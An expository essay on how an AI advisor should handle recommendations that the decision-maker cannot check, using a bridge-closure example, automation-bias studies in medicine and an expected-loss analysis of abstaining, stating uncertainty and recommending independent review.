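# How an AI advisor should act when the decision-maker cannot check its recommendation

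## What it means that a recommendation cannot be checked

An AI advisor is a system that recommends a decision to a person, who then makes the decision and is responsible for the result. People consult such systems about symptoms, contracts, investments and machinery, often because they lack the knowledge to work out the answer themselves. Without that knowledge, they usually cannot tell good advice from bad. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) traces this problem to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

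For example, a town official might be responsible for a road bridge. Sensors record how its steel girders stretch and vibrate under traffic, and an AI system analyses the readings. At six one evening, the system reports probable cracking in a main girder and recommends closing the bridge that night. The town has no engineer on staff, and the official can open the file of readings but can't interpret them. If she closes the bridge, ambulances will have to take a twenty-minute detour. If she leaves it open, school buses and gravel lorries will cross it at seven the next morning. She has the evening to decide, and the town will hold her responsible for either mistake.

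Advice is checkable if the person who receives it could find its errors with the time, knowledge and data at hand, so the same advice can be checkable for one person and not for another. A bridge engineer with the readings and a free afternoon could check the recommendation to close the bridge, but the official cannot check it tonight. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) takes a similar view of when a professional has good grounds to rely on an AI system. It considers a particular user and a particular output, because a system can score well on accuracy and still leave that user no way to inspect or contest what it produced. Advice can also be partly checkable. The official might well notice that the report names the wrong bridge but be unable to detect a bad assumption about metal fatigue.

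### Why the official cannot check

The official may be unable to check a recommendation for several reasons, and these have different remedies. The most obvious is a lack of expertise. Goldman distinguishes statements that a layperson does not understand from statements that she understands but cannot assess. If the report mentions a fall in the bridge's lowest modal frequency (the slowest rate at which it naturally vibrates), the official may not know what that means. She would understand a mention of a 40-millimetre crack in the third girder, but still could not tell whether it was true. In that case she mostly lacks data. The crack is under the deck, so a boat and a torch would help her more than an engineering degree. Experts can lack data too, and an engineer on the telephone with no readings or photographs is not much better placed than she is.

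Time is a separate limit on checking. Suppose the advisor attaches its full 300-page analysis, with every assumption laid out. Checking it would be informative, and the decision-maker could perhaps hire someone to do so by the end of the month. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes a check that is informative in principle from one that a given person can carry out. In Goldman's version of the problem, the same limits of time, cost or ability keep the novice from becoming an expert before the judgment is due.

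Someone who cannot judge advice beforehand often cannot judge it by its results either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, list the reasons: the effects of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear, a failed job application has many possible causes besides the advice, and some historical, political and interpersonal questions never get a decisive answer. In the bridge example, if the official closes the bridge and it stays standing, she does not learn whether it would have stood under the morning's traffic, because the closure kept that traffic off it. An inspection the following week could still find the crack or show that the steel is sound, but without one she cannot tell a false alarm from a narrow escape.

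Missing outcomes also make it impossible to count an advisor's successes. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that when results arrive late, near-term checks of assumptions and of the quality of the evidence may have to replace them. Those checks don't help if the decision-maker cannot carry them out either. One failure the paper lists is checking that confirms only that an output is plausible.

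### The answer, the reasons and the record

A person who wants to check advice can examine the answer itself, the reasons behind it, or how often its source has been right before. She may be able to examine any one of these even when she cannot examine the others.

Some answers are easy to check even if they were hard to produce. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the examples of a completed sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which any layperson can quickly see is working, without judging the code. If the advisor had told the official which fuse to replace in the bridge's warning lights, she could replace it and see whether the lights worked. No such test exists tonight for the recommendation to close the bridge. In that respect, it is more like another of Wei's examples, a novel diet, which takes one sentence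 to propose but years to test.

A recommendation that cannot be checked on its own can sometimes be checked when it comes with reasons. Proving that a number several hundred digits long is prime, meaning that only itself and one divide it, takes a lot of computation. But Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, explains that the result can come with a certificate, which someone else can verify quickly without knowing or trusting whoever did the work. Ordinary reasons rarely allow such a complete check. The advisor could direct the official to a rust-stained line on the third girder, visible from the footpath, and she could confirm with a torch that the line is there. She would still have to judge whether a line like that means the girder may fail, and Goldman observes that laypeople are badly placed to judge how strongly an expert's evidence supports the conclusion. Citing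 an engineering manual would not settle the question unless she could tell whether the manual supports this particular claim, as Karnatak and colleagues require.

Showing a fault is also easier than ruling faults out. Cook notes that proving a problem has a solution is typically easier than proving it has none, since one can produce the solution. Something similar probably holds for the bridge. If the AI advises closing it because of a visible crack, the official can go and look at the crack. No single photograph can show her that the whole structure is sound, so advice to keep the bridge open may be harder to support with reasons she can check.

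Someone who can follow neither an advisor's answer nor its reasons may still be able to check its track record, meaning its measured accuracy on past cases whose answers became known. Goldman's example is a predicted eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not assess the prediction, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. If a forecaster makes many such predictions and keeps being right, a layperson can conclude that the forecaster knows something, without learning any astronomy. The official could judge the advisor by its earlier alarms in the same way, provided that engineers inspected the bridges afterwards and someone recorded the results. Often the layperson has no record to consult, as with Goldman's juror, who cannot leave the courtroom to look up how rival expert witnesses have done in the past. Even if the official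 knows that 90 of the advisor's last 100 alarms were correct, he or she cannot tell from that record whether tonight's alarm is correct.

Preparation can make a recommendation easier to check. Wei points out that an answer key makes it trivial to check a proposed answer to a competition mathematics problem. Similarly, an engineer who visited the bridge last year could have left the official a single gauge to read and the reading above which to close the bridge.

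### Why better advisors make checking harder

Most people have always checked advice against their own opinion and looked again when the two clashed. The more accurate the advisor, the less likely it is that a clash means the advice is wrong. Suppose the official, on her own judgment, would make the right yes-or-no decision about a bridge 70% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the advisor's. If the advisor is right 80% of the time, it is wrong in about 37 out of 100 disagreements. If it is right 99% of the time, it is wrong in about 2 out of 100. Her disagreement is then almost useless as a warning, though an error she misses can still bring down a bridge.

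The outputs that people have to check have also changed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes older systems as producing a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score. Systems that write text or code produce long outputs that often have no single correct answer to compare them with. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, generate intermediate work faster than a person can meaningfully review it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that overseeing an AI system takes little competence where an easy check exists, but full competence in the subject for the tasks where AI is most useful, such as unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, because these have no such check. People bring those tasks to an AI system because they lack that competence.

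### Reliance and calibration

The official must decide whether to follow the advice even if she cannot check it, and she can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong. For example, she closes a sound bridge, and an ambulance has to take a longer route. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right and would have improved the decision. In this case, the girder is cracked, but she blames the alarm on a faulty sensor, and buses cross the bridge in the morning. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For instance, she closes the bridge in March because of a real crack and keeps it open in June when a loose sensor sets off the alarm.

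These terms describe behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure such behaviour, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish them from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and still follow it because they have nothing better. Counting how often people behave in these ways also does not show why they do. Karnatak and colleagues point out that a user may accept a correct output because she examined the evidence or because the interface encouraged her to defer.

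If nothing the official sees distinguishes right advice from wrong, she will follow both equally often, which limits how appropriate her reliance can be. Suppose the advisor is right in a share *p* of yes-or-no cases and she follows it in a share *f*. She then follows wrong advice (overreliance) in *f*(1 − *p*) of all cases and rejects right advice (underreliance) in (1 − *f*)*p*. If the advisor is right 90% of the time, always following it produces 10 errors in 100 cases, all of them overreliance. Following it half the time produces 5 errors of overreliance and 45 of underreliance. Following it less often therefore reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she does best to follow this advisor every time and accept its error rate. To make fewer errors than that, she needs some information that helps her tell right advice from wrong.

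A stated confidence can help a decision-maker who cannot check a recommendation, if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the advisor is right. Of 50 alarms given with 80% confidence, for example, 40 should turn out to be real. Calibration is a property of a set of statements, so a single alarm cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. A calibrated advisor can also be unhelpful. If one bridge in ten has a serious crack, an advisor that gives every bridge a 10% chance of having one is perfectly calibrated but gives the official no information specific to her bridge. Measuring calibration also requires known answers, as *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) stresses, so people who cannot judge the advice because outcomes are missing may be unable to judge the confidence either.

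Research on automation also uses "calibrated" to describe users' trust. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), a user's trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An advisor's stated confidence can match its accuracy exactly while its users trust it far too much.

### What the advisor can do instead

An advisor can do four things besides give a bare recommendation to someone who cannot check it: withhold the recommendation in that case (abstention), state how uncertain it is, give reasons that this particular person can check, or recommend an independent review. An independent review is a judgment of the same question by a person or system that doesn't share the advisor's errors. The reviewer could be an on-call engineer from the state highway department who comes out to look at the girder, but not a second copy of the same AI system reading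 the same sensors.

An advisor can combine these responses. It could tell the official that the chance of a serious crack is 80%, tell her where to point a torch, give her the number of an engineer who can be there by midnight, and recommend closing the bridge until then. An advisor that declines to recommend anything can still pass on the readings and the engineer's number. If it said only "uncertain", the official would be no better off than she was at six o'clock, and the bridge would still be open. Karnatak and colleagues come close to requiring a combination, since in their framework a system that signals a material limitation should also explain what the user should do about it.

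### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the evidence on how people treat advice comes from one experimental design, for which researchers usually cite Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). A participant, the judge, answers a question, sees an advisor's answer, and then answers again. The early advisors were human, and many are now AI systems. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction with a confidence rating, saw an AI system's prediction and explanation, and predicted again. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants worked through personal finance scenarios with four or five options each, and could keep or change their choice after seeing the AI system's response. Jones and colleagues replaced the fixed advice with a live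 conversation of up to five minutes. The experimenters know the right answer and the participant does not, so the participant is roughly in the official's position.

Comparing the two answers shows what the advice did. Suppose the bridge really is unsafe, so that closing it is right:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep open | Close | Keep open | Underreliance |
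| Keep open | Close | Close | Appropriate reliance |
| Close | Keep open | Keep open | Overreliance |
| Close | Keep open | Close | Appropriate reliance |

In all of these cases, the official's first decision differs from the advice. Researchers disagree about how to count cases where the two match. If the official and the advisor both wrongly think the bridge is safe and she leaves it open, the traditional method counts this as overreliance. A method from 2023 excludes the case because the two may have agreed by coincidence, and their agreement doesn't show whether she can tell good advice from bad. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional method, ten used the 2023 method and two used another, so two published rates of overreliance may not measure the same thing.

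For questions with a numerical answer, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, researchers can measure how far the judge moves. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats the size of that movement as a behavioural measure of trust, richer than a plain yes or no. The usual statistic is the weight of advice, which *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) defines as the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the recommendation that the revision covers:

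weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the official expects repairs to take 10 days, the advisor estimates 30, and she revises her figure to 20, she has moved 10 of the 20 days between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.5. The ratio becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* leaves out cases where the gap is less than five units. The weight measures only how far she moved. To judge whether she should have moved further, or not at all, we would need to know how long the repairs actually take.

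The design is very common. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 independent samples, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review had participants answer before they saw the advice. The official, by contrast, had formed no view of the bridge when the alarm came, and committing to an answer first may change how a person weighs the advice that follows. Twenty of the 22 studies also recruited laypeople or crowd workers, which Raees and Papangelis regard as a weakness because the tasks often had little to do with the participants' expertise or interests. Participants without expertise are suitable for studying advice that its user cannot check, but their lack of any real stake in the answer remains a problem.

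## Finding out whether the person can catch an error

Before an advisor chooses among these responses, it needs some idea of whether the person would notice a wrong recommendation. Expertise doesn't guarantee that they would, though occupation is an easy basis for a guess. Most of the relevant experiments come from medicine, and in them doctors often followed wrong advice within their own field. A structural engineer responsible for the bridge might also miss a mistake if the advisor gave her its conclusion and left her to check it.

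Catching an error takes two steps. The person has to reach a better answer than the advisor's, and she has to keep it once she has seen the advice. For yes-or-no questions that the advisor gets wrong,

share of errors caught = share she would answer correctly alone × share of those answers she keeps

If an engineer would judge 80% of these cases correctly on her own, but defers to the advisor half the time when they disagree, she catches 40% of its errors. Her degree is evidence of how well she judges cases on her own, but hardly any evidence of how often she defers. If she never deferred, she would rely on the advisor too little instead of too much, and would reject its correct advice whenever her own judgment was wrong.

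### The heart-sound experiment

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to work with an AI system that became less reliable over time. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents, who practise under supervision. The other 11 were experienced doctors, some of them specialists. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, looked at two plots of each sound, and classified each recording as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but edited its answers so that it got nine of the first ten recordings right, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with plots from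 a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers also used this group's first answers to measure how well people did without help.

Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it, whose accuracy did not fall. Participants with the AI's help could still tell a murmur from a healthy heartbeat, but they gave up correct answers. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so about 42% of the final classifications agreed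 with the AI, though some of those participants would have made the same mistake alone.

Afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse.

Participants also rated their confidence in each classification and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the AI. Among those who classified first, confidence in their unaided answers fell even though the answers were as accurate as before. That confidence had dropped measurably by the third block, while trust in the AI did not drop measurably until the fourth.

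This matters because either the person or the AI could be wrong when they disagree, and a person who has lost confidence in herself will blame herself even when the AI is wrong. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of recordings on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI really is 96% accurate, they disagree about 22 recordings in 100, and she is wrong about 19 of them. If its accuracy drops to 50%, they disagree about 50 in 100, and the AI is wrong about 40 of them. Doubting herself is therefore sensible only while the AI remains accurate. More frequent disagreement is a sign that its accuracy has dropped, but a doctor who blames her own bad ear each time will miss it. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% may have led participants to question themselves before the AI.

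The experiment has other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. In the last block, the mismatched plots may have confused people as much as the wrong answers did. Few real systems drop to 0% within 40 cases, and a doctor at work has a patient to examine as well as a recording. Adjusting for work experience and self-rated listening skill did not change the conclusions, but 11 experienced doctors are too few to determine whether seniority helps.

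### Whether experience helps

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions over other evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists it among four ways in which relying on AI may harm diagnosis, along with loss of unassisted skill, undetected failures of the model and disparities between demographic groups. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An engineer commits an error of commission if she closes the bridge because the system recommends it, despite having seen that the sensor has come loose. Ignoring a fresh crack because no alarm has sounded is an error of omission. An advisor that contacts her only when it detects a fault cannot prevent errors of omission. Most experiments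 measure only errors of commission.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether experience protects people from accepting an AI's errors. In the study, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into categories from BI-RADS, the standard system for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

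| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to the publisher's press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They caught the AI's errors more than twice as often as the beginners did, but still missed over half. When the AI's suggestions were right, the three experience groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that watched only those cases could not have told who would catch a mistake. The very experienced group had only five people, though, and the study compared different mammograms, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 images with wrong suggestions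 if they had seen no suggestion.

Experience protected people better in a later experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without an AI system, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without those false marks, but only 23% of the time with them. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way.

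Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared the public with doctors on a larger scale. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each, with help from an AI system that was right about ten and wrong about two. The system raised their average accuracy from 70% to 76%. On the photographs it got wrong, their accuracy fell by 15 percentage points if they saw only its prediction and confidence, and by 21 if they also saw an explanation written by a language model. Wrong suggestions barely affected the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin condition from a photograph.

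That result is weaker evidence that expertise protects against bad advice than it looks, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so bad advice could not reduce their accuracy much. A better comparison is with 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu explains that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, whereas a novice may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that misleading explanations made the diagnoses of 111 novice medical students less accurate, and that correct explanations gave no significant improvement.

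Learning about AI does not seem to make up for this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, and their leading diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 90%. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

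The loss on the three altered cases was probably larger than these averages suggest, since the other three contained no planted errors. The trial used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Much stronger models now exist, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the model's age hardly affects the result. Because the trial had no group working without AI, it shows how much worse doctors did with flawed advice than with sound advice, but not whether they would have done better with no AI advice.

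Together, the experiments suggest that long practice at a task helps people catch errors in it, though how much it helps varies a lot between tasks. "Doctor" or "engineer" is too broad a description to show whether someone can catch a particular error. An engineer who designs drainage may be little better than the official at reading strain gauges.

### Asking for the person's own judgment first

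If people defer too easily, one remedy is to make them commit to an answer before they see the advice. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, meaning a step that makes someone think a case through. The hope is that the advice will then update an opinion the person has already formed.

Schlicker and colleagues expected that classifying the heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer would help participants, but it did not. In the last block, participants who had classified the recording first were 52% correct, while those who had seen the AI's answer first were 65% correct. Each group had 24 people, so someone should replicate this result before anyone relies on it, but it doesn't support the idea that committing first protects people.

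Xu and colleagues' results were more mixed. They classed participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders, for physicians or for the public. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, to keep their reasoning independent. Schlicker and colleagues add that this may preserve diagnostic skill, though it makes diagnosis slower.

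An advisor can also use the question to learn what the person can do. Suppose it asks the official, before giving its own view, what she would do about the bridge that night and why. If she replies that she has no idea how anyone would decide, the advisor has learned most of what it needs from one question. An engineer might instead reply that she would compare the strain in the third girder with the strain in the second as the same lorry crossed, which would show that she has a method.

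Agreement between her answer and the advisor's is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its error about 56% of the time if its suggestions were visible, and still did so about 39% of the time if they were hidden.

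The 39% is still informative, although the difference was not statistically significant and the company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations. A difficult case can mislead a doctor and an AI system in the same way even if neither influences the other. If the engineer and the advisor both blame a crack for a change that cold weather caused, her agreement is not evidence that the advisor is right.

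### Questions about the situation

An advisor can learn more by asking about the particular decision than about the person's career. Nobody appears to have tested a set of such questions on people with real decisions to make, so the argument for them is based on how people failed in these experiments.

The advisor might begin by working out what the person can see. The official may have the raw readings, a summary screen or only a text message, and she may or may not be able to get under the deck. The advisor can often infer this without asking, since someone who pastes in a table of strain readings has them, and someone who types out an alarm message may have nothing else. It also matters whether the person has evidence the advisor lacks. If the official can see only the sensor readings the advisor has already analysed, she would need a separate source, such as a view of the girder, to expose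 a faulty sensor.

Next, the advisor can ask the official how she would notice a mistake. The question works best when the advisor names mistakes it could plausibly have made, such as trusting a loose sensor, using last year's drawings or overlooking the effect of a cold night. The official might be able to use a torch to find a loose sensor but have no way to detect the other two mistakes.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides checking a medical answer into three increasingly difficult tasks. A physician can quickly confirm that a cited source exists and contains the claim. Judging whether the AI has interpreted the source properly requires knowing the evidence and takes much longer. Judging whether the conclusion follows from all the sources together, and suits this patient, may mean redoing the work. An advisor could find out which of these tasks the person can do. Ashoo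 also describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information generated by GPT-4o. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher, so an advisor should not assume that people will catch more errors when a decision is important.

The advisor can also ask when she will learn the outcome. If she learns it only after the school buses have crossed, it can improve her next decision but not this one. Even prompt outcomes may teach people less than expected. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 105 and 118 doctors each treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the doctor immediately saw whether the patient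 had recovered.

The labels did not predict how well the drug worked in either experiment. In the first, the drug raised the recovery rate from 20% to 70% whatever the label, but the doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, but the doctors gave it to 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 68 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 47 for the others, when the correct rating was 0 for both.

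The doctors' own choices helped to hide the error. A doctor who treated 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would see about 16 of them recover, which looks like success. To find out that the drug did nothing, she would have to notice that about five of the seven untreated patients also recovered. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been reasonable, since the disease was new to the doctors and they had no other information about the patients. This is a weaker excuse for the doctors' ratings of the drug, which they gave after 60 outcomes. The advisor should also ask whether anyone will record the outcomes and compare them.

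Finally, the advisor can ask who else could look. A person who cannot catch an error herself may know someone who can, such as the contractor who painted the girders in the spring. Some errors are easiest to detect from elsewhere. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able than a treating physician to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor results across many patients. Similarly, the maker of the bridge system might see that the same model of sensor had raised alarms in six other towns that evening, which nobody standing under the girder could know.

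### How the questions can go wrong

People may overrate their ability to check. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found that experience with technology did not stop people from giving high credibility to false health information from AI. If the advisor asks, "Are you qualified to check this?", a confident person will say yes. It is better to ask how she would check, because the advisor can then judge whether her method would catch the possible error. For example, if she says she would drive over a bridge and see whether it looks all right, the advisor can tell that she would miss a crack under the deck.

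People may also underrate themselves, especially after working with an AI system for some time. The heart-sound participants lost confidence in their judgments even though those judgments were as good as before, so someone who says "I'm not sure" may be right. They also lost confidence in their unaided answers, presumably because they remembered earlier disagreements, so asking people how sure they are before the advisor reveals its answer helps only partly. An engineer who has disagreed with a faulty sensor all winter may no longer trust her own observations, and the advisor should ask what she saw before it accepts that she cannot judge.

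Xu and colleagues suggest that a system could adapt to people who defer heavily, for example by asking how confident they are or by arranging a second human opinion when its advice changes their first assessment. But these people are hard to identify. In the melanoma task, the deferential participants were 66% accurate without help, against 73% for the others. Part of that gap follows from how the group was defined. The AI was wrong about only two photographs per person, and someone who was bad at the task could easily misjudge both without deferring. An advisor that has seen a person accept two bad recommendations can't yet tell whether she deferred or didn't know the right answer.

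Questions can also insult people. An engineer with 20 years of experience may stop reading if the advisor asks whether she understands metal fatigue. According to Medical Economics, highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to override algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate. Losing the engineer's attention when the advice is right could do as much harm as overestimating her when it is wrong. The advisor can reasonably ask either an engineer or a clerk, "Can you get under the deck tonight?" It helps to add the reason, for example that a loose sensor would produce the same readings as a crack.

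If the advisor infers the answers instead of asking, it avoids insulting the person but may judge her unfairly. Spelling mistakes, unfamiliar English and a modest job title are poor evidence about whether someone can judge a weld, and a retired shipyard worker may know more about cracked steel than the official's superiors. If the advisor assumes that the person cannot check something, it should state the assumption so that she can correct it.

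The official has the evening to decide and can spare two minutes for the advisor's questions. But if a loaded gravel lorry were approaching the bridge, the advisor should first recommend stopping it, then ask its questions.

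## Comparing the possible responses by expected loss

Once the advisor has some idea of how well the person would decide alone, it can compare its possible responses by their expected loss, which is the loss each would cause on average. To calculate this, the advisor multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The numbers in this bridge example are made up for illustration.

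Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss of 100 units, whether the official closes a sound bridge or leaves a cracked one open. Two thirds of cases are clear and the rest are doubtful. On her own, the official decides correctly 70% of the time in both kinds of case, and she follows any advice she gets. The advisor is right in 95% of clear cases and 65% of doubtful ones, and it can tell the two kinds apart. A review by an engineer adds a loss of 5 units, for the fee and the delay. The engineer catches 60% of wrong recommendations but also overturns 5% of right ones, and the official follows the engineer's conclusion.

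### The bridge calculation

If the advisor always stays silent, the official is wrong in 30 cases out of 100, so the average loss is 30. If it always gives a recommendation, the loss is 5 in a clear case and 35 in a doubtful one:

(2/3 × 5) + (1/3 × 35) = 15

Always advising therefore halves the loss, although in doubtful cases the advice is worse than the official's own judgment. Staying silent in those cases lowers the loss there from 35 to 30 and brings the overall average down to 13.3.

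Review lowers the expected loss further. Out of 100 doubtful recommendations, 35 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 21 and misses 14. The reviewer also overturns 3.25 of the 65 right ones, which makes 17.25 wrong decisions in total. The reviews themselves add 5, for a total loss of 22.25.

| What the advisor does | Loss in a clear case | Loss in a doubtful case | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
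| Always stays silent | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Recommends a review every time | 11.75 | 22.25 | 15.25 |
| Always advises, without review | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| Advises in clear cases, stays silent in doubtful ones | 5 | 30 | 13.3 |
| Advises in clear cases, recommends a review in doubtful ones | 5 | 22.25 | 10.75 |

Reviewing everything is slightly worse than reviewing nothing. Only 5 in 100 clear recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer catches 3 of them but also overturns 4.75 of the 95 right ones. Review therefore raises the loss in a clear case from 5 to 6.75, before counting any loss from doing the review itself.

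These figures depend heavily on the reviewer's independence. Suppose the reviewer reads the same faulty sensor as the advisor and so catches only 20% of its errors. Reviewing a doubtful case then has an expected loss of 36.25, compared with 35 for unreviewed advice and 30 for silence. Even if the review itself added nothing to the loss, the total would be 31.25, still worse than silence. If the review adds 5, the reviewer has to catch about 38% of the advisor's errors before review beats silence.

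### Chow's rule for declining to answer

The choice between advising and staying silent follows a rule from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule was written for pattern recognition systems, which sort inputs into categories and can decline to sort a difficult one. Let *c* be the loss from declining, as a fraction of the loss from an error. The system should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 − *c*.

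In the bridge example, the loss is 30 for silence and 100 for an error, so *c* is 0.3 and the advisor should speak only when it is more than 70% likely to be right. The official's accuracy is also 70%. If silence causes loss only through the mistakes she makes alone, the advisor should speak when it is more likely than she is to be right.

The threshold therefore depends on how often the decision-maker would be right without the advice. The advisor needs to be more than 90% sure to advise an engineer who would be right 90% of the time, but only more than 50% sure to advise someone who would otherwise toss a coin. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule that allows for this by letting the loss from declining vary from case to case.

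An advisor can apply the rule without knowing its exact probability of being right. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if *c* is 0.2, the system should answer if its probability is 88% or 96%, so it only needs to know that the probability is above 80%.

### What a review is worth

The value of information is the expected loss of the best decision without the information, minus the expected loss with it. In a doubtful case, the best choice without a review is silence, which has an expected loss of 30. With a review, the expected loss is 17.25, not counting the loss of 5 from the review itself. The review is therefore worth 12.75, well above the 5 it adds.

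*Quantifying the benefit of SHM* (Bolognani, Verzobio and colleagues, 2018) applies this calculation to structural health monitoring (SHM) sensors on a real footbridge at Princeton University. In its hypothetical scenario, a lorry has struck the bridge and there is a 30% chance of serious damage. Closing the bridge and the road beneath it for a month would cost $139,800, and a failure would cost $881,600. Without sensors, leaving the bridge open has an expected loss of about $264,500, so an owner who minimised expected cost would close it. With sensors, the owner could keep it open when the strain had barely changed. This reduces the expected loss from $139,800 to $84,600, so the readings are worth $55,200.

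A review has no value if it cannot change the decision. Similarly, according to *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, a final test for tuberculosis is useful only if its result could push the probability of disease across the threshold for treatment. In the clear bridge cases, the advisor's recommendation is still correct about 61% of the time when the reviewer objects to it. An official who knew this would keep following the advisor and have no reason to pay the reviewer.

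This also explains how a free review can do harm. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers to collect and use free evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Good's theorem doesn't apply to the official in this example, who obeys whoever spoke last instead of weighing the evidence. *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring* (Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) lists a similar case among the known exceptions, in which a maintenance manager who has to follow a code blindly may prefer not to have the information.

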